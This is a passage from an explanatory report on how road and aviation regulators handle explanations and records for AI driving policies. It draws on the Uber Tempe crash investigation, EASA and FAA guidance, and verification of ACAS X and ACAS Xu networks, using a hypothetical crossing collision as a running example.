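The event that triggers recording also matters. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, describes how hard it is to define a dataset that also covers near misses and emergency manoeuvres. In the crossing case, the car drove on safely in 95 of 100 runs. A recorder triggered only by collisions would save no images from those runs, although the policy made the same mistake in all of them.

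The list also omits most of the data the engineer needed to replay the failure, including the network's Q-values, recurrent state and saved weights. Without them, an investigator couldn't tell whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or underestimated the risk.

### No duty to explain a single decision

The UN rules come closest to requiring an explanation of a car's actions in their provisions on the safety management system. An April 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs shows that the guidance links the reporting of occurrences to their analysis and to improvements in the system. A manufacturer that reports a collision therefore needs some account of the cause, but it can choose the method. An explanation such as "The car underestimated the risk, and retraining fixed it" might be enough, even if nobody had tested whether the diagnosis was right.

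Japan has asked for more discussion of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to choosing an action. Its October 2026 paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises concerns about limited visibility into these systems' decisions, trouble reproducing those decisions, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. It proposes that regulators identify the issues, consider whether these systems need their own requirements, and then draft amendments. End-to-end AI is listed for the second phase of work on the UN rules, with draft proposals due by January 2029.

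The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes instead of setting technical requirements for the AI. Manufacturers would then not need to have a model approved again after every update. But regulators could confirm that a company investigates failures without themselves checking whether any particular explanation is true.

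In September 2026, the UK pointed out a more basic enforcement problem with Regulation No. 185: some requirements have no instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. A new duty to explain decisions would need both a requirement and instructions for assessing it, but researchers have not yet agreed on a fidelity test that an authority could use.

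### European, British and American road rules

The EU already had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers safety management, test scenarios, virtual testing and reports on vehicles in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, adding an annex on automated valet parking and a clause on suppliers in the safety management system. That clause matters when a carmaker buys its driving policy from another company, because the carmaker may not have the policy's weights or training records.

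In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform British technical requirements. The act adds its own system of authorisation, licensing and supervision, but the government still has to write much of the detailed legislation. The act makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame.

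The US federal government does not approve vehicle types. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. They have five days to report a crash in which someone dies, someone is sent to hospital or a pedestrian is hit.

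| Rules | Before the car drives itself | After a collision at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An authority reviews the safety case, audits the management system and may run its own tests | The manufacturer reports the occurrence, and the recorder supplies data |
| EU 2022/1426 | An authority approves the driving system | The manufacturer reports data on vehicles in use |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government authorises the vehicle | Regulators can demand information, and inspectors can investigate |
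| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle | The company reports the crash within five days because it involved a pedestrian |

The American report gives the location of the crash, the weather, the vehicle's speed and movement, any injuries and a written narrative. It doesn't have to include an analysis of the driving policy, and the company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The 15 proposed topics include safety cases, testing and data recording, but none is devoted to explaining a system's decisions.

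### What investigators reconstructed after the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report shows how much investigators can learn when a car records the intermediate outputs of its driving system, although the report does not describe that system as a reinforcement learning policy.

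| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her, and the class changed to "other" |
| 2.6 | The class changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The class changed again, and the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system found that she was in its path and that steering around her was no longer possible |
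| 0.2 | The system began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

Each time the system reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the road, although she was steadily crossing it. The system waited one second between detecting the danger and slowing down because Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for that long in case the alarm was false.

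The log showed when these things happened, but investigators needed to know about the design to understand why. The design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which a recording of a single journey could not have proved. The board said the immediate cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

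Uber later ran a modified version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, the new version classified Herzberg correctly and began to brake about four seconds before the original impact. The engineer uses the same kind of replay at the crossing. Uber could run it because it had kept far more data than a basic crash recorder stores.

A seven-second recording would have included the first detection at 5.6 seconds. But the table is readable only because the software assigned each object a class and a predicted path. An end-to-end policy might produce no such list, in which case the recording would contain only the camera images and the car's movements. GlobalAutoRegs shows that the group drafting the UN recording rules has discussed how to define "detected objects". Even a perfect list of them would show only that the crossing car had detected the pedestrian, not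 that the network predicted a collision penalty of 2.6 when the correct value was 5.0.

### Explanations for aviation's three audiences

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more specific guidance on explanations than the road regulators have. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the explanations people need during a flight from those they need before or after it.

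| Audience | What EASA wants the developer to provide |
|---|---|
| Developers and certification staff | Methods for explaining the model and its outputs, chosen to fit what each group needs to know |
| Pilots and air traffic controllers | Clear, relevant explanations, with a level of detail and timing that suit the situation |
| Safety investigators | Recorded data from which they can explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and a way to retrieve it |

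A saliency map might help a developer find a fault but be useless to a pilot who has a few seconds to react. The objective for investigators also requires more than the road rules do, because the developer has to work out which data would explain the system's behaviour and then record them. That would be a strong reason to store the crossing car's Q-values.

The concept paper is guidance, however, and it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, leaving reinforcement learning for later work. In November 2025, EASA issued a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, which also leaves out reinforcement learning. Consultation ran until February 2026, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A developer of a reinforcement learning policy can use EASA's objectives as a model but can't yet rely on them as a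 complete route to approval.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It sets out principles instead of explanation requirements, and proposes to start with lower-risk uses and build on existing aviation standards. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A policy with frozen weights is "learned" AI, so regulators examine the same version that is used in flight.

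### ACAS X and the value of an inspectable policy

ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision, shows what regulators gain when they can inspect a policy directly. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with a large cost for a near collision and smaller costs for unnecessary alerts. They then solved the Bellman equation by computer, working backwards from the possible outcomes, and stored the expected cost of each advisory in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

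ACAS X doesn't learn by trial and error, because its designers supplied a model of how aircraft move. Like a DQN, it assigns a value to every action in every state, but it stores each value as a separate entry in a table. An engineer who finds a bad entry can trace it to the model, the penalties or the spacing of the grid. Recomputing the table from the same inputs gives the same values, because the process uses no random seed.

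The table has too many entries for a person to read, but a program can check them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived mathematical conditions under which an advisory keeps two aircraft apart, given assumptions about how the pilot responds. They compared these conditions with an ACAS X table and found situations in which its advisory was not safe. A table that passes this check can still be dangerous if real pilots respond more slowly than assumed.

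The table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up about two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes, but the networks can't be checked one entry at a time, as the table could.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues recovered part of this ability with Reluplex, a formal verification program. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Reluplex proved several safety properties for whole ranges of inputs. When the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advisory or report that there is no conflict, but Reluplex found a situation in which one of the networks did neither.

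A later proposal by Damour and colleagues combines the two forms. It uses the networks where a program can prove that their advice agrees with the table, and the original table entries everywhere else. This needs less memory than the full table and still provides a trusted answer where the proof fails.

None of this transfers easily to the crossing car. Five numbers describe an encounter well enough for ACAS Xu, but the car's policy receives a camera image, and no one has a table of correct actions for every street. If a separate part of the car's software chose actions from a few measurements, regulators could check that part much as they check ACAS X, but they could not use the same approach to check the camera system that supplies the measurements.

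### How the AI Act reaches cars, aircraft, trains and ships

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws. The transparency and human oversight duties described for medical devices therefore apply to a carmaker only after the Commission has written them into vehicle rules. The same applies to rail systems and marine equipment, so the act doesn't by itself require train or ship operators to explain a policy's decisions.

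### The evidence file for the crossing case

If the collision at step 40 had happened on a public road, the manufacturer would need to sort its findings by purpose. In the safety case, it would have to persuade an authority that the repaired car is safe. In the incident report, it would have to describe the collision quickly, probably before anyone knew the cause. The recorder would have to preserve facts that nobody could recover later.

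The diagnosis has no fixed place in this file, but it can support the safety case. An authority has better reason to trust the retrained car if the manufacturer can show that the lead vehicle no longer suppresses braking. The manufacturer should present the diagnosis with the tests that could have disproved it, such as a comparison with the control network retrained on ordinary driving.

| Finding | Where it belongs | Does a rule require it? |
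|---|---|---|
| Collision rates at crossings that neither policy met in training, with their upper bounds | Safety case | Evidence of safety, yes; this particular test, no |
| Regression tests on other roads, and checks of the simulator against real driving | Safety case | Yes, in general terms |
| Time, place, speed, injuries and whether the automated system was driving | Incident report | Yes |
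| Cause of the failure and the planned repair | Safety management records, then an updated safety case | Analysis and improvement, yes; a method for finding the cause, no |
| Camera images, vehicle movements and activation times | Recorded data | Yes, under UN Regulation No. 185 once it is in force |
| Q-values, recurrent state, random seeds and the exact checkpoint | The developer's own logs | No road rule names them |
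| Shares of the margin for the pedestrian (+0.7) and the lead vehicle (−1.3) | Supporting evidence for the diagnosis | No |
| Predicted and measured collision penalties (−2.6 and −5.0) | Supporting evidence for the diagnosis and the repair | No |
| Probes, influential training records and surrogate trees | The developer's own investigation | No |
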